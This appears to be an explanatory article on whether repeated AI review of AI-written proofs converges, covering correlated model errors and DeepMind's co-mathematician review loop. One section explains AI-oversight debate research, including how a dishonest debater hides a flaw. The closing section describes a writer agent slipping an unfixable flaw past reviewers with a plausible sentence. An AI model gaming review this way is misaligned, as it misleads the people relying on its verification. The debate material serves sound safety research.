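# Whether AI-assisted mathematics converges when AI checks and explains AI output

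## What it means for repeated AI checking to converge

In AI-assisted mathematics, AI models do part of the research that people used to do alone. They search for examples, write proofs and, increasingly, check and explain proofs that other models wrote. A proof is an argument that a statement must be true, and mathematicians count the statement as a theorem only once they believe the proof. Models now write proofs faster than people can read them, so mathematicians and AI companies have started using models to read them too. But a model that checks proofs also makes mistakes. A second model can check its work, and a third can check the second's, but it is not obvious that these checks ever settle on a verdict, or that the verdict is correct.

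### Informal and formal proofs

Most mathematics consists of informal proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose and which a reader must judge. For example, two odd numbers add up to an even one because they can be written as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, and their sum is 2(m + n + 1). The reader supplies the rest, such as that m and n are whole numbers and that "even" means twice a whole number. In a research paper, an expert can need an afternoon to fill in a step that the author left out, and whether a step is "clear" depends a good deal on the reader.

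A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a program can check, often Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, accepts or rejects each proof by mechanical rules. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines a letter from a stranger in Erode, in southern India, containing what might be a brilliant proof or nonsense. Finding out which would take hours of line-by-line study, but if the stranger had written it in a proof assistant's syntax, the program could check the logic instead.

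Translating a proof into Lean is the slow part, and can take months or years by hand, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. But an AI system called Gauss, from the start-up Math, Inc., has turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean.

A kernel checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, which is less than people tend to assume. Suppose someone formalizes the theorem about odd numbers and mistakenly requires each of the two numbers to be both odd and even. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them can be proved, and the kernel accepts the proof. Judging whether a formal statement says the same as the theorem people mean, called statement matching, is a separate task. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) add in *The Industrialization of Noise* that the kernel is itself software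 that somebody has to trust.

### What a reviewer does

A reviewer here is an AI model asked to find errors in a proof. It takes over some of the work of a human referee, the expert a journal asks to judge a paper. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, divides the referee's job into five questions: whether the argument has gaps, whether the paper proves what it claims, whether the result matters, whether others can read and use it, and who gets credit through publication. AI reviewers mainly check for gaps in the argument.

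In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study he and four colleagues did for the MathArena project. They had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on the arXiv, the public archive where mathematicians post their work, and search for explicit counterexamples. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from the next two months. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. But more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and Gehrunger allows that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, which could also explain the drop.

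In a review loop, one model writes, a reviewer objects, the writer revises, and the review starts again. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in a research system from Google DeepMind. An AI agent writes up its result and submits the report to several reviewers, which check the logic, the references and the output of any code. Their objections go back to the agent, and the same reviewers read the next version. The report passes only when every reviewer approves it. If the agent can't get its report approved, it can escalate, and the system then marks the work as unfinished and warns the user. Zheng and colleagues have seen this loop settle on a flawed argument and have also seen it fail to end.

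### False acceptances, false objections and wrong signs

A reviewer makes a false acceptance when it passes a flawed proof, and a false objection when it reports an error that is not there. A writer who believes a false objection may break a correct step while trying to fix it.

Checks that catch more flawed proofs also tend to reject more sound ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reviewer misses a certain flaw 20% of the time and raises a false objection to a sound proof 10% of the time. If three reviewers must all approve and their mistakes are independent, the flawed proof gets through with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, down from 20% with one reviewer. But a sound proof gets through with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of sound proofs go back for repairs they do not need.

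The improvement also depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. If all three miss the flaw for the same reason, the flawed proof still passes 20% of the time, and a hundred reviewers would do no better than one. A shared blind spot like this is realistic. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports a project to translate a proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean. It warns that automated reviewers can share the proving agents' bias toward getting each piece of code to compile, whether or not the pieces add up to the intended theorem.

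The flaw can be tiny. Suppose an author works out some quantity on page 3 as (x − 3)² + 1, which is never zero, and divides by it on page 40. If the plus sign should have been a minus, the quantity is (x − 3)² − 1, which is zero at x = 2 and x = 4. The division is then invalid at those two values, and whatever the author concluded from it is unsupported, even if every other page is correct. If nothing later relied on the quantity being nonzero, the same slip would be a misprint. To tell which it is, a reviewer has to follow the quantity through the rest of the paper. Harmless or easily repaired errors are also common. In the 656 older papers, Proofs and Prompts puts errors with a simple repair at 30%, about five times the share of major ones.

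A sixty-page proof by Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, failed at a single step. Fukui claimed to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) consists of nine different square numbers. One step relied on certain polynomials not being squares, but it needed the stronger claim that they never take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. A journal's reviewer had rejected the paper as probably wrong without looking for the error, and suggested formalizing it in Lean. To do so, Fukui had to write the missing claim as a separate hypothesis, which made it clear that the paper didn't prove it.

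### Agreement, correctness and understanding

Repeated checking of a proof converges if, from some check onward, every verdict is the same, whether "accept" or "reject". Nobody can observe this directly, since five acceptances in a row don't rule out a sixth reviewer finding an error. In a review loop the text also changes between checks, so a new verdict may reflect a better proof or only a different one.

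The definition allows the final verdict to be wrong. Whether the reviewers come to agree, whether their shared verdict is correct, and whether people come to understand the result are separate questions, as small made-up cases are enough to show.

Repeated checks can converge on a wrong verdict. For example, a model might claim that if two whole numbers satisfy a² − ab = a² − b², then b = 0. It factors both sides to get a(a − b) = (a + b)(a − b), then cancels a − b to get a = a + b, so b = 0. Three reviewers might accept this proof, and then ten more, because canceling a common factor looks routine. But when a = b, canceling a − b means dividing by zero, which is invalid. The numbers a = b = 3 satisfy the equation even though b is not 0, so the claim is false.

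People have done this without machines. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula, according to which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for any solid with flat faces. Euler took for granted in his proof that a solid has no holes or cavities. The total is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula applies to.

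A review loop can fail to reach a verdict even when the first draft is correct, as with the one-line proof about odd numbers. Suppose a reviewer objects that the proof ignores negative numbers, although it already covers them because m and n may be negative. The writer adds a separate case for them. Another reviewer calls that case redundant, the writer removes it, and the original objection returns.

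Suppose a program checks four million arrangements to show that a certain shape cannot tile a certain board, and every checker correctly confirms the result. If the board were one row longer, nobody could say whether the shape tiles it without running the program again. The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 is a far more significant case of this kind. As Fukui points out, mathematicians certified it in Lean before anyone had written the argument out for human readers. How much that matters depends on what one thinks proofs are for. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding is the point of academic mathematics, and that an impenetrable solution is barely progress even when it is correct.

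### Why a counterexample settles faster than a long proof

Some AI results need almost no repeated review. For example, a single counterexample disproves a universal claim, and people can often check it directly.

The Jacobian conjecture is the best recent example. It was well known enough that the mathematician Stephen Smale put it on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* notes. It concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then some other polynomial map undoes the first one. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three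 dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable, for which this is false. Terence Tao, another mathematician, wrote it out in a blog post, What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z for the three inputs, the three outputs are:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. For example, the last output at the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but is routine algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day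 of the announcement.

Understanding why the determinant is constant took more work. For it to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish at once, which at first looks like an unlikely coincidence. Tao explains most of it in his post. A cubic polynomial that splits into three linear factors can be written in three ways as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, which is why there are three points. For one step, Tao still had only a calculation and no completely satisfying geometric explanation.

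The two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture is still open. In 2004, after spending about a hundred hours checking every detail of Carolyn Dean's argument and finding it correct, a mathematician announced that she had proved it. According to a January 2006 comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* page, the planned lectures never took place and Dean was still trying to repair a flaw.

Even a hundred hours of careful checking can leave doubt about a long proof, because a single wrong step can invalidate it and a reader may miss that step. If a proof has a thousand steps, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is only about 37%. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, with some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that the referees worked for years and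 ended up "99% certain". Hales and others finished a formal proof in 2014.

Some counterexamples are harder to check than the Jacobian one. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, contrasts the Jacobian counterexample with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often a given distance can occur among points in the plane. The unit distance counterexample uses algebraic number theory. It has to work for larger and larger sets of points, so checking it means checking a proof.

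### Proofs in minutes, refereeing in days

Zheng and colleagues estimate that an AI system can produce a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while a human expert may need days to verify it. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance and observes that many of the profession's institutions and incentives developed under scarcity. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Cohn acknowledges that going through an AI solution is usually easier than solving the problem from scratch, but says that it can be exceptionally unpleasant and slow, and that mathematicians get less credit for it.

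Human refereeing had little spare capacity even before AI. In interviews cited by Fukui, editors of leading journals said that they judge a paper's importance first, and that the later check for correctness takes a long time and doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. The error had gone unnoticed because mathematicians rarely check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

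Mathematicians disagree about what to do with the surplus of unread machine proofs. DeMillo and Lipton think the community owes these proofs no attention, and that whoever produces a result has to show that it matters. In Proofs and Prompts, Gehrunger advises mathematicians to have an AI model check every manuscript before posting it, and many seem to be doing that already.

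## The argument that more AI checking may not settle a proof

Under the right conditions, a handful of AI checks can make it almost certain that a proof is correct. The argument that more checking may not settle a proof has no single author, and people have arrived at parts of it for different reasons. Some have measured how often different models make the same mistake. Others ask what justifies trusting the last check in a chain, an old question in philosophy. Researchers in AI safety found that a flaw in a long argument can be so hard to locate that even someone who knows it is there can't point to it.

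### What five approvals are worth

Suppose that half of all proofs are correct, and that a reviewer passes 90% of correct proofs and 20% of flawed ones. (These numbers are invented.) Of 1,000 proofs, 450 correct ones and 100 flawed ones pass the first review, so a proof that passes has about an 82% chance of being correct. A second reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, passes 405 of those correct proofs and 20 of the flawed ones, which raises the chance to 95%. Each independent approval multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 1, so after five approvals they are about 1,845 to 1, a 99.9% chance that the proof is correct.

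Now suppose that one flawed proof in ten has a flaw that no reviewer can see. Reviewers pass those 50 proofs 90% of the time, the same rate as correct ones. After five reviews, on average 295.2 correct proofs are left, along with 29.5 that have an invisible flaw and 0.1 that have a visible one. A proof that has passed five times is therefore correct with probability 90.9%. Further reviews hardly change this, because they remove correct proofs and invisibly flawed ones at the same rate.

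| Approvals in a row | Probability correct, if reviewers can see every flaw | Probability correct, if one flawed proof in ten has an invisible flaw | Share of correct proofs that get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% | 76.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 87.4% | 81% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 90.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90.9% | 35% |

As the last column shows, requiring unanimous approval rejects many correct proofs. Only 59% pass all five reviews, and the other 41% receive at least one false objection. If three approvals out of five are enough, 99% of correct proofs pass, but so do about 6% of the visibly flawed ones. Both figures improve with more voters. According to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is right more often than not. But a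 proof with an invisible flaw passes a majority vote as often as a correct one, so the ceiling stays at 90.9%.

The ceiling also depends on how many proofs were correct to begin with. If one in ten is correct, then 1,000 proofs include 100 correct ones and 90 with an invisible flaw, and no number of approvals can raise the probability that a proof is correct above 53%. A proof with five approvals is therefore much less likely to be correct if it attempts a famous open problem, where most attempts fail, than if it proves a routine lemma.

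Some repeated checks have no such ceiling. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, discuss the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime. The computer picks a random number and does a short calculation with it. A prime always passes. Every odd composite number (one that is a product of smaller numbers) passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks, so ten rounds let one through less than once in a million tries. An older test, based on a theorem of Fermat's, has no such guarantee. Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass it for every pick that shares no factor with them. When their prime factors are large, that is nearly every pick, so repeating the test is almost useless.

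Nobody has proved that AI reviewers catch every kind of flaw with some minimum probability, as the Miller–Rabin test does for composite numbers. Experiments are needed to find out whether some flaws pass repeated AI review, much as Carmichael numbers pass the Fermat primality test for every base coprime to them.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. On a four-option question, chance alone would make them match a third of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports that the 2025 study covered more than 350 models and that the rate was 60% on some benchmarks. The correlation was stronger between models from the same developer. It was also stronger between more accurate models, so better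 reviewers may be less independent of one another.

Later measurements support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote was wrong even though some model was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are typical among human forecasters.

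Kohli's own experiment comes closest to a panel of reviewers. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. For each of 1,000 items, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. To express how much the panel's votes were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average pairwise error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

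k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The nine had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 judges. Adding more of the same kind can't take the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. (The ceiling in the invented example is also 90.9%, by coincidence.) Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that differ from the crowd's, since people often disagree about such sentences. Mathematics leaves less room for such disagreement, so the panel's figures may not apply there.

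#### Different families, same errors

A natural remedy is to choose reviewers from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 models and short claims that were either true or false. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability of false agreement is

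p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the share of flawed proofs that two models would both pass if their errors were independent. If each model passes 20% of flawed proofs, this term is 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the total is 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, within and across model families, by reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they fitted the readout another way, pairing across families raised it slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they used the models' written answers, as many as 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, even after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes.

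The formula also shows why accuracy can matter more than diversity. Suppose two reviewers improve, so that each passes 10% of flawed proofs instead of 20%, but their error correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.6. The chance that both pass a flawed proof still falls, from 8% to 6.4%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 4% to 1%.

Gorbett and colleagues can find some errors that models share without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and separately about "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. The same method would expose a reviewer who passes both a proof of a statement and a proof of its negation. It can't detect the more worrying errors, where models consistently accept the false statement and reject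 the true one.

#### When every model fails at once

The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three reviewers each miss a flaw half the time. Either exactly one of them misses it or all three do, and the four possible cases are equally likely. Any two reviewers look independent, since both miss the flaw a quarter of the time, as often as two coin tosses both come up heads. But all three also miss it a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent reviewers would. If the four equally likely cases are instead that nobody misses the flaw or exactly two reviewers do, each pair still misses it together a quarter of the time, but the three never all miss it.

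Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted the problems that every model got wrong. Chen's explanation of these failures has the same form as the example with invisible flaws. All models fail together on a share π of problems, and on the rest each fails independently with probability α. The chance that m models all fail is then π + (1 − π)αᵐ. If π is 5% and α is 20%, a single model fails 24% of the time, five models all fail 5.03% of the time, and adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%.

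All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. That 5.2% rate is more than twice what Chen's statistical models predicted from the correlations between pairs of AI models. Some of the 17 failures may come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading. Chen lists MATH-500 among the benchmarks that models have nearly solved, but the best model scored 83.6% in this test.

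Another of Chen's results does not depend on how hard the subject is. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions when they were multiple-choice, but when the same questions came without options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Reviewing a proof ends in a choice between two verdicts, but finding a flaw is open-ended, with no list of possible flaws to choose from.

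*QEDBENCH* (2026) provides direct evidence about proofs, unlike the evidence above, because it compares human experts with AI judges on university-level proofs. In one case, a proof about networks drawn in the plane needed the network to be in one piece but never said so. A human expert gave it half marks, and the AI judges deducted too little for the omission. In other cases, a judge correctly described a fatal error but still gave a generous score. The judges on a panel can therefore all be too lenient, as well as all miss the same errors. Stricter instructions might be enough to correct the leniency.

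### Objections count for more than votes

In the study of Colombian law, models that had the right answer were sometimes outvoted. A reviewer that finds a real flaw in a proof has an advantage over those models because it can point to the step that is wrong. Someone can then check that step, and if the objection holds up, eight approvals from other reviewers don't matter. This advantage is lost when the panel decides by majority vote. If every objection is followed up, the panel fails only when all its members miss the flaw.

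This is the best reason to think that repeated review can work despite correlated errors, and Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, uses AI models in roughly this way. Idrissi, a mathematician, gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads the argument critically. The objections often save time. But the models' errors are not independent, Idrissi writes, so "I do not treat agreement between models as independent confirmation." Idrissi worries most about an unnoticed extra assumption, or a theorem applied where its conditions fail, surrounded by a lot of sensible mathematics.

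Liu (2026) takes a similar position in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*. Liu, a statistician, produced a long technical proof with a team of AI agents in about three days, then spent another day repairing defects. A collaborator then ran two more audits with a model from a different company. Liu counted agreement among the agents as evidence for further checking and called the paper a preliminary report because no person had yet gone through every line.

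Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they could have disagreed in many ways. Three approvals might come from three careless readings, but two models are unlikely to reach the same complicated formula through unrelated mistakes. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) reports that two runs on an economics problem derived the same unusual expression from different directions, without seeing each other's output. Koren takes this as a sign that the expression is a real feature of the problem. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the mathematics in both runs, and models often make the same mistakes. Koren's evidence for the value of objections is stronger. When a model from a second company tried to refute the first model's work, the two caught three of their own false claims.

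The share of invisible flaws can also shrink. A later model may easily spot a flaw that no current reviewer sees, or a search for counterexamples may expose it without anybody reading the proof.

Following up every objection adds work, though. If each reviewer independently raises a false objection to 10% of correct proofs, five reviewers will raise at least one against 41% of them, and someone has to decide which objections are sound. If another model decides, its decisions need checking too.

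### Does every check need another check?

David Hume described this difficulty in 1739, in the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* on skepticism about reason (1.4.1). Hume argued that the rules of mathematics may be certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. Confidence in a long calculation is therefore a judgment about how reliable the person doing it is, which can only be probable. That judgment also comes from a fallible mind, so it calls for a second judgment about its reliability, then a third, and so on. Hume thought that each new doubt removes some of the remaining confidence and that, because the doubts never end, none would be left eventually.

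Hume knew that in practice mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, more confident still when their friends approve it, and most confident when the learned world accepts it. His explanation was that people can't help forming beliefs, and that the mind loses track of the chain of doubts after the first few.

Under the heading "Who Checks the Checker?", DeMillo and Lipton's essay
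addresses checks done by software. They think that automation has only hidden the regress. They say that accepting a machine-checked proof requires trusting the model that wrote the argument, the translation into formal language, the compiler, the operating system and the proof checker. They cite a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust it, because the tools that turn the code into a running program could have been tampered with. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, asks who watches the watchmen when an AI has written a formal proof.

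#### Why confidence need not run out

Hume was right that every further doubt reduces confidence, but the reductions can shrink fast enough that even an endless series of doubts leaves most of it intact. Suppose the first check of a proof is 90% reliable, the check on that check 99%, the next 99.9%, and so on. If the proof's standing depends on all the checks being right, and they fail independently, confidence in it is the product of their reliabilities, which falls from 0.9 to 0.891 to 0.8901 and settles at about 0.89.

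The chances of error do have to shrink fast. If every check is 90% reliable, the product falls below one half after seven checks and tends to zero. Steady improvement may not be enough either. If the chances of error are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, each check is better than the one before, but the product 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 and so on still tends to zero. Nearly everything in it cancels, leaving 1/2 after nine checks and 1/10 after 81. In general, the product tends to a limit above zero exactly when the chances of error add up to a finite total and no check is certain to fail. The series 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on has a finite total, while 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 and so on grows without limit.

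Multiplying is also too pessimistic, because it gives a proof no chance of being correct if the check was faulty. A proof can be correct even if the reviewer who approved it was not paying attention. In the invented example, one approval raises the probability from 50% to 82%. If there is a one in ten chance that the approval was meaningless, and so left the probability at 50%, the overall probability is 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 79%. More doubt about the reviewer would bring the figure closer to 50%, but not below it. Hume's regress can therefore cancel what the checks added, but it can't by itself make a proof less credible than it was before any checks.

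AI review therefore depends on whether the higher checks are much more reliable than the lower ones. Asking the same model to review its own reviews gives no reason to expect that. A proof checker such as Lean is the obvious candidate for a much more reliable check, and regular tests on proofs already known to be correct or incorrect are another. Idrissi asks how anyone would know that a system is still reliable after people stop checking it, since an update or a new subject could change its performance, and proposes continued independent audits. These audits limit how long a decline can go undetected, but they take up expert time for as long as people use the system.

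Tanswell and Berg accept that AI systems may become arbitrarily reliable, but argue that a proof from such a system never gives the kind of justification that mathematics requires, partly because nobody can be sure that a model has learned the same concepts as people. They think checking doesn't help because AI-written proofs are harder to check than human ones. They also report the opposite attitude, from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Someone who distrusts a computation can run it again on another machine, and someone who is still worried can formalize it. Much of this disagreement is about what justification means. Buzzard's attitude seems sufficient for deciding whether repeated checking reaches the right verdict, as long as the next check is of a different kind.

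### Flaws that nobody can locate

A reviewer may have strong evidence that a long argument contains an error without knowing where the error is. This problem came up in work on debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018 as a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes recursive debate. One model makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it. An opposing model picks one to challenge as false. The first model then splits that claim, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. If every claim splits into ten, the original claim has a million parts after six rounds, but the judge has to look at only one. For example, if a false proof cancels a − b from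 both sides of an equation, the opponent would pick the cancellation, and the judge would only have to decide whether a − b can be zero.

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with debaters of unlimited computing power, this method lets a judge get correct answers to problems far beyond the judge's own reach. But it requires the opponent to know which part to pick. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail, and named the failure the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. The problem arose on its own in their experiments, which suggests that debaters don't need much cunning to produce it.

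Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims a 617-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible values of the smaller factor into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that no number in it divides the 617-digit number. Exactly one of these thousand claims is false. The opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test, which shows almost at once that the number is composite. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them for a well-chosen number of this size. The opponent therefore has to guess which claim to challenge, and 999 times out of 1,000 it picks a true one. The judge then sees the challenge fail and rules for the dishonest debater.

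It would not help if the judge accepted the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, because anyone can say that about a correct proof too. The journal reviewer who called Fukui's magic-square paper probably wrong, without looking for the error, turned out to be right, but the same report would have applied equally to a sound paper by an unknown author.

#### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

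Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the opponent an estimator, which assigns a probability to each of the smaller claims instead of having to find the false one. The first model, now the prover, must pick a claim whose probability it considers wrong and say whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate then continues with that claim.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. This allows for one of them being false, so the estimator isn't committed to the number being prime. To win, the prover has to name a range for which 99.9% is clearly wrong, which requires knowing where the factor is. The prover doesn't know that either, so making an argument whose flaw nobody can find now hurts the prover.

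The theorem has two halves, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that an honest estimator can beat dishonest provers on average, with computing effort comparable to theirs. The estimator doesn't need to know the true probabilities, only to give numbers that the prover can't tell apart from them. Completeness means that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it can split the problem into parts it can solve and the split is stable. A split is stable, roughly, if small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't have a large effect on whether the whole claim is true.

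The protocol can reject an argument even when its conclusion is true. If the 617-digit number really is prime and an honest prover uses the same thousand ranges, all thousand claims are true, but the estimator again puts each at 99.9%. The prover can object that a probability is too low, but only by a tenth of a percentage point. The judge can barely distinguish this from the dishonest case, so the protocol rejects the argument both times. An honest prover would have to find a better argument, such as a short certificate of primality that a computer can check. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument makes the protocol miss a correct result but doesn't make it accept a false one.

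The problem must also break into parts recursively. Both a "yes" and a "no" answer must have supporting arguments that could in principle be checked with the help of human judgment, which the theory takes as the standard of truth. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any particular answer. It also depends on training to produce models that play the game well.

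The first version of the theorem, in a 2025 preprint, was wrong. It defined stability through conditional probabilities, the chance that one part is true given what is true of other parts. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each part by itself. Three of the paper's current authors found and repaired the error.

Much of this may not carry over to mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the stability condition is natural where people make imprecise judgments, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many rough estimates. But an ordinary long proof is close to the worst case. It needs every step, so a tiny doubt about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A prover would need to add evidence that doesn't depend on every step, such as a second proof of a key lemma or a check of special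 cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for software, where a programmer can supply many tests and no single test has to be decisive.

An earlier protocol, from 2024, avoids the problem by dropping the recursion. The debater must write out the whole argument in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance, which lets an honest debater win with reasonable effort. For most purposes that is far too much writing, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate. Mathematics is unusual in having a practical way to write out the whole argument, the formal proof. The kernel checks every step, so nobody has to guess which one to challenge.

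## Google's AI co-mathematician, whose reviewers can agree on a flaw or never agree

The AI co-mathematician, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2026, has no kernel to settle a dispute about a proof. All its proofs are informal, and a piece of work counts as finished when a group of AI reviewers approves it. Zheng and colleagues, who built the system, report that the reviewers sometimes approve an argument that is still flawed, and sometimes never reach agreement at all. (A newer Google system, Cogentic, had written the main theorems of two number theory papers in Lean by December 2026, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).)

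### From a question to an approved report

The system consists of AI agents, which are Google's standard Gemini language models with different instructions and tools. The agents share a file system and send each other messages. The user mostly talks to one of them, the project coordinator. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a mathematician wants upper bounds for variants of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. The project coordinator first asks which variant the user means and whether any new bound would do. It then drafts a research question and a list of goals, and starts work once the user approves them.

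Each goal gets one or more workstreams, each with a coordinator that hands out tasks. One specialized agent searches the literature, another writes code, and Gemini Deep Think, a Google system for hard reasoning problems, attempts the proofs. In the sofa example, one workstream collects known methods, a second designs a search program and proves that its output would be a rigorous bound, and a third runs the search. Within a workstream, a coding agent can't mark a program as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts both the code and the answers that the tests expect.

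At the end, the workstream coordinator writes a report, with margin notes on where the claims came from, and submits it for review. The same reviewers read every version, and all of them must approve the report. The review loop may never end, so Zheng and colleagues let a workstream coordinator escalate to the project coordinator when it can't get its report approved. The project coordinator can also ask the user for help. For instance, when the sofa search proves too slow, it asks whether the user has an idea for ruling out more cases.

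### How a flaw can disappear from view

Zheng and colleagues call the review process a dynamical system, meaning one that changes step by step according to a rule. Each step is a round of review and revision, which changes the draft and what the agents remember. The process can continue forever, or it can settle, which happens when no reviewer objects to the draft. Ideally it settles because the proof is correct, but it also settles when the proof has a flaw that no reviewer notices.

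A writer will normally repair a flaw if it can. If it can't, it still needs everyone's approval, and any change that makes the objection go away will get it. The earlier false claim that b must be 0 whenever a² − ab = a² − b² is an example. The proof cancels a − b, and a reviewer objects that a − b might be zero. The writer can't repair the proof because the claim is false, but it might add, "We may assume that a and b are different, since the other case is immediate." Mathematicians often write sentences like this, so the reviewer could well accept it, even though the skipped case is exactly the one where the claim fails.

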